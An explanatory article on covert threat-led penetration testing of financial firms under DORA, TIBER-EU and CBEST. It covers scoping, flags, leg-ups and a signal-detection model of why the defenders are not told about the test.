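# Covert, threat-led penetration testing: attacks on live systems that the defenders are not told about

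## What a covert penetration test is and who requires one

In a covert penetration test, skilled testers attack an organisation's live computer systems with its consent but without the knowledge of the staff who defend them. In the United Kingdom, financial regulators request such tests from important firms, and European Union law requires many of the largest banks, insurers and market operators to undergo them. The usual form is threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), in which the testers imitate the attackers whom intelligence analysts consider likely to target that firm. TLPT is also the legal term in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets out how financial firms must withstand and recover from computer failures and attacks.

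In a hypothetical test, an analyst on the night shift at a large bank sees an alert that an account from the marketing department has logged in to a server in the payment system. The account's owner is on leave. The analyst concludes that someone has stolen the password, disconnects the laptop used for the login and wakes the incident manager, who suspects a criminal gang. Neither of them knows that a hired team obtained the password weeks ago with a forged email, or that the bank's management approved the payment system as a target. A few senior colleagues know, and they follow the response without revealing this.

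### How it differs from other security tests

Firms test their security in several ways, and the names for these tests overlap. The simplest is a vulnerability scan, in which a program checks the firm's machines for known flaws, such as missing updates, and reports any it finds. The firm's technical staff often run the scan themselves. It usually takes hours and doesn't involve breaking into any system.

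In an ordinary penetration test, a tester spends days or weeks trying to exploit flaws, typically in one application or network, and the people who run it know about the test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed EU rules on threat-led penetration testing (TLPT). In its preamble, the Commission says that ordinary penetration tests are useful for finding technical and configuration weaknesses, often in a single system in isolation, but do not follow a targeted attack through a whole firm, including its people, procedures and machines.

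In an announced exercise, the defenders may talk through a scripted crisis around a table or work openly with the testers on a live attack. Practitioners call the second format purple teaming because it mixes the "red team" of attackers with the "blue team" of defenders. Announced exercises tend to last hours or days. Everyone involved can learn from them, but because the defenders know an attack is coming, the exercises give little evidence about whether they would have noticed one on a normal working day.

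A covert threat-led test is broader and longer. The testers attack the live systems behind the firm's critical or important functions, meaning the services whose failure would seriously harm the firm or its compliance with the law. They may also target employees, for instance by tricking someone into opening a file. They try to reach "flags", which are agreed points inside the target systems. Under the European Commission's rules, the active attack should last at least 12 weeks, and the intelligence work before it typically takes about four more. Only the small team that runs the test, the firm's management body, the outside providers and the authority know about it, because defenders who expected an attack would watch more closely than usual.

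The words "penetration test" in the legal term can therefore mislead a firm choosing a supplier. The Commission warns firms to make sure the people they hire can run an intelligence-led attack on a whole organisation, not only penetration tests.

### The parties to a test

Two frameworks have shaped how these tests work in Europe. The UK financial regulators use CBEST, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains it to the firms that take part. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) and describes its five teams in *What is TIBER-EU?*. The two frameworks divide the work in much the same way under different names.

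| Party | What it does | Name in CBEST | Name in TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control team | Runs the test from inside the firm and keeps it secret | Control group | Control team |
| Defenders | Protect the systems, unaware of the test | Not listed as a party | Blue team |
| Threat intelligence provider | Studies the firm and its likely attackers and writes the scenarios | Threat intelligence service provider | Threat intelligence provider |
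| Testers | Carry out the attack | Penetration testing service provider | Red team testers |
| Authority | Oversees the test | Regulator | TIBER cyber team |

The gap in the CBEST column results from how the assessment is designed. The guide lists the parties who exchange information during an assessment, and the defenders are not among them.

"Defenders" covers more people than the analysts who watch the alerts. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) defines the blue team as all staff of the firm and its outside suppliers who are not in the control team and do not know of the test. The European Commission defines the group more narrowly, as those who defend the firm's systems, but counts help desks, infrastructure services and incident managers among the typical defending jobs. At a bank that has outsourced its computing, many of the people who are not told about the test may work for another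 company.

The threat intelligence provider must always come from outside the firm. The testers may sometimes be the firm's own employees. This saves money, but the ECB points out that insiders already know what the firm can detect, which a real attacker would have to find out. EU law therefore limits the practice. A firm that uses its own testers must bring in external ones for every third test, and a team that mixes the two counts as internal. Banks that the ECB classes as significant may not use internal testers.

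An official at the authority, called the test manager, follows each test from beginning to end with at least one deputy. The firm is responsible for running the test and for its outcome, but the test manager can refuse to recognise a test that breaks the rules.

### From CBEST to a legal duty

CBEST has been in use since 2014. The Bank of England shares it with its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. In the 2024 edition of the guide, the Bank notes that threat-led testing frameworks have since multiplied around the world, and that a firm active in several countries can undergo one assessment that covers both CBEST and a foreign framework.

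The Netherlands set up its own scheme, TIBER-NL. The ECB and the EU's national central banks then jointly developed a common European framework, TIBER-EU, and published it in May 2018. Countries could choose whether to adopt the framework, which was not a law, and those that did published national versions under their own labels, such as TIBER-DE in Germany. The ECB now lists 20 adopting countries, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are not EU members. The framework is not limited to finance, and a country may extend it to telecommunications or utilities.

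DORA, which the EU adopted in December 2022, made this voluntary practice mandatory from 17 January 2025. The act required its technical rules to follow TIBER-EU, according to the *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, which the ECB wrote for the large banks it supervises directly. The ECB also revised TIBER-EU to match the rules, in a version dated January 2025. The Commission adopted the rules as Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 in February 2025, and they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 18 June, five months after DORA began to apply.

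According to the ECB, DORA and the delegated regulation set out what a test must achieve, and TIBER-EU explains how to carry it out. Only DORA and the delegated regulation are legally binding, and they prevail where TIBER-EU differs from them. A firm that completes a test under a national version of TIBER-EU will also satisfy DORA, provided it meets its authority's formal requirements.

### Who must undergo a test, and how often

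The tests are expensive and pose some risk to live systems, so the European Commission restricts them to firms for which they are justified. Article 2 of the delegated regulation bases the choice of firms on both fixed categories and the judgement of the national or European authority.

Some firms fall under the duty because of the type of firm they are. They include banks that regulators have identified as systemically important, globally or within a country, and the companies that belong to them. They also include every central securities depository, which records who owns shares and bonds, and every central counterparty, which stands between buyer and seller in a trade and guarantees it.

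For other firms size decides:

- A payment institution comes in if it handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the two preceding calendar years.
- An electronic trading venue comes in if it had the largest national market share in, for example, shares or derivatives in both of those years, or more than 5% of the EU market.
- An insurer has to clear two sets of thresholds. The first includes gross written premiums above €1.5 billion and technical provisions, the money it sets aside for claims, above €10 billion. To clear the second it needs premiums above €3 billion, provisions above €30 billion, or more than a tenth of all insurers' assets in its country.

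Firms in these categories are presumed to need testing, but the authority can exempt a firm. It considers the firm's importance to the financial system, the risks its technology carries and how mature its defences are, including whether it can monitor its systems continuously and detect events in real time. The authority can also require tests from types of firm that the list leaves out, and the Commission mentions crypto-asset service providers as one group to consider. The firms selected are mostly large, and the ECB designed TIBER-EU for firms whose technology and security are already fairly mature.

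Article 26 of DORA requires a designated firm to undergo a test on live systems at least every three years. The authority can ask for more or fewer tests depending on the firm's risks. Three years was already the norm under TIBER-EU, which the ECB attributes to the cost and staff time involved. If a significant bank supervised by the ECB has volunteered for a TIBER test since January 2025, that test does not count as its compulsory one or change when the compulsory one is due.

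The UK has no comparable thresholds. According to the Bank of England, a firm undergoes CBEST in one of three circumstances. The regulator may request it as part of the normal supervisory cycle, from a list that the PRA and FCA regularly agree on. The firm may ask for an assessment as part of its own security programme, with the regulator's agreement. Or the regulator may request one after an incident, to check that the firm has fixed what went wrong. An EU insurer can therefore tell from published accounts whether the presumption applies to it, but whether a UK insurer is tested depends on the regulators' priorities at the time.

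### How far the first compulsory round has got

By late 2026 the first EU round of tests was under way but, judging by the authorities' reports, far from complete. The Dutch financial markets authority (AFM) reported in *DORA-update 7* (August 2026) that the first firms in the Netherlands began their compulsory tests in 2025, but it did not say how many. Austria moved more slowly. About a year after DORA took effect, its Financial Market Authority (FMA) reported in *Increased cybersecurity* that it and the Austrian central bank had identified and informed the firms concerned and had finished a preparatory pilot phase.

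The ECB oversees these tests at the largest banks. In its annual report on supervision in 2025, the ECB says it set up a team that year to oversee them and describes the tests as a new supervisory tool. The law firm A&L Goodbody lists threat-led penetration testing among the planned activities in its summary of the ECB's work programme for 2026 to 2028. These sources do not give the number of tests completed across the EU. A three-year cycle that started when DORA took effect would run until January 2028, so a firm that had not begun by the end of 2026 was not necessarily late.

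### A test without a pass mark

According to the ECB, a TIBER-EU test is meant to reveal strengths and weaknesses from which the firm can learn, and its outcome is "not a pass or fail". At the end, the firm receives an attestation, a signed confirmation that the test followed the rules. Authorities in other countries can then accept the test, so the firm does not have to repeat it for each of them.

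The attestation covers how the test was conducted, not how well the bank defended itself, so a bank can receive one even if its defenders noticed nothing while the testers reached every flag. If someone tips off the defenders, the bank can lose the attestation however good they are. The ECB allows a test manager to invalidate a test on grounds that include a breach of secrecy, foul play and gross negligence. The firm may continue an invalidated test for its own benefit, but the test will not count. At a significant bank, the ECB can also end a test that breaks the rules and order a new one.

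The tests are not graded, but their findings can still have consequences for the firm. The AFM passes the summary of each test and the firm's repair plan to its supervisors, who check that the firm carries the plan out. Supervisors are more closely involved in the UK, where the regulator's team on a CBEST assessment includes the firm's supervisors as well as cyber specialists, and they use the results to form a view of how secure the firm is. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to have a test manager supervise the same firm while the test is running.

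## Why telling the defenders changes the result

Covert tests are kept secret because defenders are expected to behave differently if they know about them. In recital 9 of the delegated regulation, the European Commission says, without citing evidence, that security staff who knew of a planned or ongoing test would probably be "more observant and alert than during normal working conditions", which would alter the outcome.

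The prediction is plausible, but it combines two possible effects. An analyst who knows of a test might become better at telling attacks from harmless activity, or might become more willing to call activity an attack. Either change would raise the number of attacks caught, but the second would also produce more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, separates the two.

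### How expectations change a decision

An analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors a firm's alerts, must decide whether to escalate each alert for investigation or close it. Escalating a real attack is a hit, and closing it is a miss. Escalating harmless activity is a false alarm.

Suppose we could score how suspicious each alert looks to the analyst. The scores of harmless alerts form a bell curve, and the scores of attacks form a second curve of the same width, centred higher. The curves overlap because a login from abroad at 3 a.m. may come from a thief or from a colleague on a business trip. The analyst's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the analyst cannot tell attacks from harmless alerts. At d′ = 2, the average attack looks more suspicious than about 98% of harmless alerts.

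The analyst also needs a criterion, the score above which they escalate. With a lower criterion, the analyst catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, while d′ stays the same.

The best place for the criterion depends on how common attacks are and what mistakes cost. Let p be the share of alerts that are attacks. For any given alert, the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable such evidence would be if the alert were an attack than if it were harmless. If correct decisions cost nothing, escalating is the cheaper choice whenever that ratio exceeds

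β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Rare attacks raise β, so the analyst should demand stronger evidence, while more serious consequences from a missed attack lower it. In practice, misses and false alarms have different consequences, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes sorting alerts as cost-sensitive for this reason.

For an analyst with d′ = 2, a miss might be 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 alert in 1,000 is an attack, β is 999/100, or about 10. With curves of equal width, the criterion is d′/2 + (ln β)/d′, which is 2.15 standard deviations above the average harmless alert. About 44% of attacks and 1.6% of harmless alerts score above it. If management announces a test and the analyst comes to expect that 1 alert in 20 is an attack, β falls to 0.19 and the criterion falls to 0.17 standard deviations above the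 average harmless alert.

| Expected share of attacks | β | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.19 | 97% | 43% |

The analyst's skill is the same in every row. A regulator who saw only the last row would think the bank caught nearly every attack that raised an alert, although on an ordinary day it would miss more than half. Catching more attacks also means escalating more harmless alerts. Among 1,000 alerts containing one attack, the analyst would escalate about 16 harmless ones on an ordinary day and about 430 after the announcement.

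Published figures suggest that d′ = 2 is reasonable, if slightly high. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, reports that second-level analysts typically detect 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alerts, which gives a d′ of about 1.6 to 2.1. At 1.6, announcing the test would have a larger effect, raising hits from 26% to 97%. However, analysts who catch 85–90% of attacks already escalate readily, so a warning can improve their detection rate less.

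The assumed rarity of attacks matters more, and the sources disagree about it. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) says a typical SOC may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, of which over 51% are false, while *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes false alarm rates above 95% as common in intrusion detection systems. If nearly half of all alerts were real attacks, analysts with these costs should already escalate almost everything, and an announcement would change little. In the model, an announcement has a large effect only where attacks are rare among the alerts. Attacks by a patient intruder, who leaves few traces, are probably that rare, but the published rates don't count such intruders separately.

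### What people miss when targets are rare

The model specifies where the criterion should be, and psychologists have measured where people actually put it, mostly using pictures. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar results for trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

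In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's searches when targets were rare, mostly appearing in 2–5% of trials, with their searches when targets appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. In the worked example, too, skill stays constant while readiness to say "attack" changes.

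The true effect may be smaller than 1.8. The largest shifts came from small studies, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, participants did not adopt a stricter criterion without such feedback. Analysts seldom get this feedback. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, note that cyber-defenders pass suspicious traffic to other teams and know little about how the case ends.

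Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) attributes the misses to people mentally disengaging when they rarely find anything. If so, announcing the test would still change the result, because the analysts would pay closer attention. They might catch more attacks without the flood of false alarms, and nobody could then tell from the escalation figures that they were behaving unusually.

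*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that screening images stay in view until the expert moves on, whereas the signals in older vigilance studies appeared only briefly. Alerts resemble baggage images and mammograms in this respect, because they usually wait in a queue. But an analyst can also look up an account's history or call its owner, and this extra evidence may make the first impression less decisive than it is with an image.

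### Experiments with security tasks

A few experiments have varied the rate of attacks in security work itself. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants in a simulated office job 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell faster the rarer the attacks became. The participants played clerks, so the result applies most directly to the employees whom testers try to trick with forged emails. Those employees are also defenders under the ECB's definition.

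Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues tested a task closer to the work of a SOC. For 40 minutes, 24 volunteers watched a scrolling list of network addresses and pressed a key when an address and port number at the top matched an entry below. They detected 72% of the signals when 5% of updates contained one, and 83% when 20% did. Almost all of the gap came from the faster list, which had 16 updates a minute. Volunteers watching it caught 56% of signals at the lower signal rate and 77% at the higher one, while those watching at half the speed caught 89% at both rates. These percentages are rough, because only six people were tested in each combination of speed and signal rate. The task was also artificial, since a program could have found the matches.

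The clearest test of alert triage gave a weaker result. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 people recruited at a US university played junior analysts. They judged alerts about users who appeared to log in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. One group saw 25 real attacks and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 attacks and 43 false alarms. The typical participant caught about 85% of the attacks in either group, and the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The group that saw fewer attacks took about 40% longer.

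That group's escalations were also much less often correct, with a median of 33% against 80%. Most of this drop comes from the rarity of attacks, because someone who sees few attacks has few chances to be right. If the second group had escalated attacks and harmless alerts at the same average rates as the first, only about 31% of its escalations would have been correct. The averages do differ in the direction signal detection theory predicts. When attacks were rarer, participants escalated 69% of them instead of 78%, and about 23% of the harmless alerts instead of 28%. The experiment was too small to show whether this difference was more than chance. Even its lower attack rate, 14%, is far above the 1 in 1,000 of the worked example.

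The same article summarises a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, who trained people on simulated alerts, either 52% or 12% of which were real threats. They then tested everyone on a set in which 32% were real. People trained at the higher rate caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. A lower criterion alone cannot produce both effects, so practice with frequent attacks seems to have improved their skill too.

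### What changes when people know

These experiments varied how often attacks occurred. An announcement changes what people believe before they have seen any attacks, and that may have a different effect.

The nearest experiment to an announced test is *Phishing for the Truth*, in which 117 people role-played an employee managing 50 emails. The experimenters told only half of them that the study was about recognising phishing, the use of forged emails to steal information. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. They had become better at telling forged emails from real ones, not just more suspicious of every message. The worked example holds d′ constant, so it may leave out part of a warning's effect. But a SOC might gain less from a warning, because analysts with thousands of alerts a week cannot take longer over each one.

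Telling people how common attacks are may have less effect than telling them what is being tested. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* describes an experiment that varied whether participants knew what share of the emails were phishing. The main patterns, including a limited ability to detect phishing, held in every condition. However, *A Controlled Experiment* cites several studies in which operators who learned that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on its alarms at roughly those rates.

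Experience can also outweigh an instruction. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) trained 48 students as virtual firefighters who had to remove explosive cylinders from a burning building. Students who had trained with many explosives and then moved to a building with few kept removing harmless cylinders, although the researchers had accurately told them that there would be fewer explosives. A SOC analyst faces the opposite change, from few attacks to more. Tai and colleagues cite an experiment on that kind of change, where people used to rare targets searched for longer once told that targets were common but still missed many of them. An analyst who has closed harmless alerts for years may therefore move only partway down the table after an announcement.

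### Evidence from hospital inspections

Hospital staff under inspection are doing their real jobs, so they have more at stake than laboratory volunteers. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without notice, but staff know about an inspection once it has begun. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of those admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. The gap was 0.12 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the patients. It was larger in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%.

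In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compares the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car. The researchers could not show which behaviour had changed, and measures such as infection rates and deaths from cardiac arrest stayed the same. Still, the result supports the Commission's prediction about people at work. The size of the effect in hospitals is a poor guide to its size in a SOC, because most hospital deaths do not depend on whether someone was paying attention that week, while the handling of an alert depends on it directly. Inspections are also short, and nobody knows whether analysts would stay unusually alert throughout a test of 12 weeks or more.

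A Danish trial by Ehlers and colleagues, however, found that unannounced hospital inspections were no better than announced ones at detecting quality problems, as *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (2026) reports. This may be because inspectors look largely for lasting faults, such as poor procedures, which hospitals cannot easily hide or fix before an announced visit. Penetration tests also find lasting faults, such as a badly configured server, which is vulnerable whether or not the defenders expect an attack. Secrecy should therefore matter most for the part of the test that measures how well defenders detect and respond to attacks.

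### Where awareness may matter little

An analyst cannot escalate an alert that the sensors never raise. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues point out that many sensors compare network activity with known attacks, so an intruder may avoid detection by slightly altering the code of a known attack. *Cutting the Fuse* describes attackers who use the system's own legitimate commands, which look statistically like normal work. If the sensors raised an alert for only one in ten of the testers' steps, raising the analyst's hit rate from 44% to 97% would raise detection from 4.4% to 9.7% of steps, leaving most of the attack undetected. The firm's main problem would then be its sensors, and the test would reveal this whether or not the defenders had been told. But defenders who knew of the test could also make the sensors more sensitive or search the logs by hand, so even here a warning could change the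 result.

Telling the defenders also makes less difference when the attack is noisy. If the testers set off five alerts, analysts who judge each one independently with a hit rate of 44% have a 94% chance of catching at least one. A warning would then mainly help them detect the attack sooner. In practice the judgements are unlikely to be independent, because an analyst who has closed one odd login as harmless will probably close the next one like it.

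Another objection is that regularly tested staff may always suspect a test. A 12-week attack every three years takes up about 8% of the time. Suppose the analyst in the worked example knows this schedule but not the date, and would expect 1 alert in 20 to be an attack during a test and 1 in 1,000 otherwise. On average, the analyst would then expect about 1 alert in 210 to be an attack, and would catch 74% of attacks and wrongly flag 9% of harmless alerts. In the model, knowing that tests happen raises the hit rate by more than half as much as a specific warning does.

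A test isn't necessarily spoiled if staff are always half expecting one. That is their normal working condition, and a real criminal will meet the same alertness. The US military has made some use of this effect. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reports that US Pacific Command approved year-round attacks by its testers in the 2015 financial year. Suspicion distorts the result only if it rises during the test itself, for example because of a rumour. This is one reason the control team takes such care over secrecy.

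Suspecting a test can even make defenders less careful, because an analyst who thinks an intruder is probably a hired tester may see a miss as less serious. If 1 alert in 20 were an attack but a miss seemed only twice as bad as a false alarm, β would be 9.5 and the hit rate would fall back to 45%, almost the same as on an ordinary day. Staff who expect their managers to judge them on the test would presumably react differently.

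### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare SOC staff who knew about a test with staff who faced the same attack without knowing. The case for recital 9 therefore depends on studies of similar tasks. These mostly find that people detect more when they expect something or know they are being watched, but they cannot show how large the difference would be in a bank's SOC.

The tools for such an experiment exist. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method of injecting synthetic attacks into a SOC and scoring how well the analysts identify and investigate them. The paper uses this method to compare two configurations, one of which produced fewer irrelevant alerts. Researchers could instead keep the configuration fixed, warn a random half of the analysts, and compare the two groups' hits and false alarms.

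Announced exercises and covert tests differ in more than secrecy, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of telling the defenders. DOT&E contrasts exercises of one or two weeks with longer operations in which its testers have time for stealthier reconnaissance. If defenders caught fewer of the attackers in the longer operations, the cause might be the extra time for reconnaissance as much as the lack of warning.

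## How a test runs, from scope to replay

A TIBER-EU test can take well over a year, although the attack itself may last only 12 weeks. The rest of the time is spent choosing targets, studying likely attackers and, after the attack, working out with the defenders what happened. The table follows an invented bank, Veldhaven, through a compulsory test. Its dates fall within the limits set by the European Commission and the ECB.

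| Step | Dates | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 1 September 2025 | The authority's decision to test the bank | A letter to one contact person |
| Initiation | To 14 November | The letter | Project plan, code name, control team |
| Scoping and hiring | To 27 February 2026 | The bank's list of critical or important functions, suppliers' offers | Approved scope with flags, signed contracts |
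| Intelligence | 2 March to 2 April | The scope, the bank's own information, public and criminal sources | Intelligence report with three scenarios |
| Test plan | 7 to 24 April | The scope and the intelligence report | Approved plan of attack, including possible leg-ups |
| Active testing | 27 April to 24 July | The plan, leg-ups where needed | Flags reached or missed, a log of every action |
| Reports | 27 July to 18 September | The testers' log, the defenders' records | One report from each side |
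| Replay and purple teaming | 22 September to 1 October | Both reports | A shared account of the attack, ideas for repairs |
| Summary and remediation plan | To 27 November | All earlier findings | Test summary, plan of repairs |
| Attestation | 18 December 2026 | The approved summary and plan | Signed attestation |

### Choosing what to attack

Veldhaven is a significant bank, so the ECB is its testing authority. The ECB can oversee the test itself or assign it to a team at a national authority.

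Preparation may last up to six months. Within the first three months, the bank must send the test manager a project plan, a code name and the name of the control team's leader, who then recruits the other members. The weekly estimates in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) add up to between about 410 and 950 hours of work for the leader over the whole test.

Hiring the intelligence provider and the testers can be slow, so the ECB lets banks start hiring before the notification arrives. The bank must finish hiring before the intelligence work begins, and the authority can stop it from signing with suppliers that don't meet the requirements.

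Meanwhile, the control team writes the scope document, which lists every critical or important function the bank has identified and gives the reason for leaving any out of the test. As a rule of thumb, the ECB considers ten functions enough for one test. Veldhaven has identified 13 and includes eight. The European Commission tells firms to consider, among other things, how far other institutions depend on a function, how easily they could replace it and its symbolic or political status. Veldhaven leaves out a service for small investment funds, for example, because the funds could quickly move to another bank.

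For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one flag. A flag usually stands for harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, meaning that an attacker could read secret data, alter data or stop a service. Veldhaven's flags include these:

- **Payments (integrity):** change the recipient of a dummy payment that is waiting for release.
- **Customer records (confidentiality):** copy a marked file from the database.
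- **Online banking (availability):** gain the administrator rights needed to shut the service down, and stop there, because the testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical function.

The flags determine where an attack should end, but testers may enter through any part of the bank's network, such as a laptop in the marketing department, and work their way towards the payment system. The bank's management body approves the scope document, and then the authority does.

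### From intelligence to a plan of attack

The threat intelligence provider searches for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, vulnerable software, and employees' posts that could make a forged email more convincing. It also assesses who might attack the bank, why, and how. The ECB allows four to six weeks for this work.

The provider then proposes scenarios that together cover every function in scope. After hearing from the provider, the testers and the test manager, the leader of the control team selects at least three. The intelligence report must describe the selected scenarios end to end, from the attacker's first approach to the final harm. At least one must threaten availability, at least one integrity and at least one confidentiality. One scenario, which the ECB calls "scenario-X", may depart from known threats and depict a possible future attack.

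Veldhaven chooses three scenarios: a criminal gang redirects payments, a state-backed group steals customer records, and an extortion gang threatens to shut down online banking. These target only three of the eight functions in scope. The ECB accepts such gaps because the choice of attacks depends on the threat intelligence. The attestation must name any function in scope that the testers did not test, since readers who saw only the scope would overestimate how much of the bank was attacked.

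The testers spend two to three weeks turning the scenarios into a test plan. For each scenario, they describe the expected route, when they should reach each milestone and what help they may need if they fall behind. They also list the techniques they may and may not use and the ethical limits on tricking employees. The control team and the test manager must both approve the plan. The ECB expects the testers to improvise when something blocks them, as a skilled attacker would, but they need approval to change the plan itself, for instance by adding a target or moving a flag.

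### The attack

The European Commission bases the 12-week minimum for active testing on experience with TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) excludes the time spent writing the plan and the reports from this minimum. Testers may run the scenarios one after another or at the same time. Veldhaven's testers run their three scenarios at the same time, because running them in sequence would leave only four weeks for each in a 12-week test.

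The plan divides each attack into three stages, which the ECB calls "in", "through" and "out". The testers get into the bank's systems, move through them to the target and act on it, and then withdraw. They report their progress to the control team and the test manager at least once a week. They also log every action so that the defenders can later compare the log with their own records.

In the payments scenario, Veldhaven's testers start by sending forged emails to 12 employees in the marketing department. Two open the attachment, but security software on their laptops blocks the program hidden inside it. The testers try other ways in, but none has worked by 22 May, the plan's deadline for getting inside.

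A real gang could spend months on preparation and further attempts. It could also bribe or threaten an employee, which the testers' contract forbids. The ECB notes that knowledge of a firm's internal network is often the hardest thing to obtain lawfully and ethically. If the test stopped when the testers got stuck, the bank would learn nothing about the defences around its payment system.

### Grey-boxing and leg-ups

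The bank can compensate for these limits by giving the testers information before the attack or help during it. In a "black box" test, the testers start with only what an outsider could find. In a "grey box" test, the bank also tells them something about the people, processes and systems they will attack. The bank decides how much to share, but the ECB says it should be information an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. In the ECB's experience, firms that share more relevant information gain more from the test.

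A leg-up is help that the control team gives testers who cannot advance on their own. The European Commission allows it only where no reasonable alternative exists, but counts a lack of time or resources as a valid reason. It distinguishes leg-ups that provide information, such as a server's name, from those that provide access, such as a working account. The ECB rules out giving testers direct access to a flag or switching off security controls for them.

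Before the attack, the plan describes each leg-up the testers might need and states who will grant it, by when and how. The control team prepares the accounts or devices early, because an unusual request to the help desk during a test could arouse suspicion. Both the control team and the test manager must approve each leg-up, and the testers record it in their report.

On 22 May, Veldhaven's control team gives the testers a laptop and an ordinary employee account. The testers use these to explore the network for four weeks but can't work out which server releases payments, so the control team names it. On 3 July, the testers change the recipient of the dummy payment and reach the flag.

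### What a leg-up does to a result

The captured flag shows that someone with an employee's access and knowledge of which server to attack could redirect a payment, but not that an outsider could have obtained that access or found the server. By starting inside the network, the testers in effect changed the scenario from an attack by an outsider to one by a dishonest employee.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the testers had a 20% chance of getting in during the first four weeks, and a 70% chance of reaching the flag once inside. Their overall chance of capturing the flag would be 14% without the laptop and 70% with it. If the report left out that leg-up, Veldhaven would look five times as vulnerable to these testers as it was.

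But a real gang can keep trying. If it made 12 four-week attempts, each with an independent 20% chance of success, it would have a 93% chance of getting in and about a 65% chance of capturing the flag. The result with the leg-up would then be the better guide to the danger from a patient gang. However, assuming that the attempts are independent overstates the gang's chances, because software that blocks one malicious attachment will probably block similar ones, and every attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice.

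The reason for a leg-up also matters. If the testers needed it only because they ran out of time, the test provides little evidence about the defence they failed to pass. At Veldhaven they tried several methods and the defences held, which is evidence that those defences work, at least against those methods. That evidence still stands even though the testers later captured the flag.

Leg-ups can also make the defenders look less observant than they are. Stealing an account might have raised an alert, but the control team issued this one through the normal process, so the defenders had nothing unusual to notice. Naming the server also spared the testers a search that someone might have detected. Grey-box information given at the start can distort the result in the same way. To judge the defenders fairly, the bank should count only the steps at which they had a real chance to detect the attack.

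Withholding leg-ups can make defences look stronger than they are. A control team that wanted a flattering result could leave the testers stuck at the first obstacle until the 12 weeks were over, and the report would then contain few weaknesses in the inner systems. The ECB therefore tells control teams not to delay leg-ups unduly, and the deadlines in the plan make such delays easier to spot.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also asks the testers to judge how skilled an attacker would have needed to be, since an attack modelled on a state's hackers may turn out to need only an intermediate hacker with existing tools. It also asks what the testers could have done with more time and resources. These judgements help readers interpret a flag captured with assistance, although the test itself cannot confirm them.

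### Telling the defenders

If the defenders discover the attack, the control team has ways to continue the test. The defenders at Veldhaven don't discover it, and on 27 July the control team leader tells them that a test has taken place.

The testers must submit their report, which covers both failed and successful routes, within four weeks of the end of the attack. The defenders use it to write their own report, due within ten weeks of the same date. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), they set their actions alongside the testers' timeline and explain why they failed to detect particular steps. The ECB suggests they search all their logs for traces of each step.

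This search helps the bank find the right repair. If a step left no trace, the bank may need to connect another system to its monitoring. If the logs recorded the step but no alert followed, it may need a new detection rule. If an analyst saw an alert and closed it, the problem lies in the analyst's decision. The defenders may reject the testers' findings, as long as they explain why and discuss their reasons with the testers.

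That discussion takes place in the replay, when testers and defenders go through the attack together step by step. Veldhaven's testers say they first queried the payment server at 2 a.m. on 24 June. The defenders find that an analyst received an alert for this query and closed it as routine maintenance. Both sides then discuss what would have made the query look suspicious.

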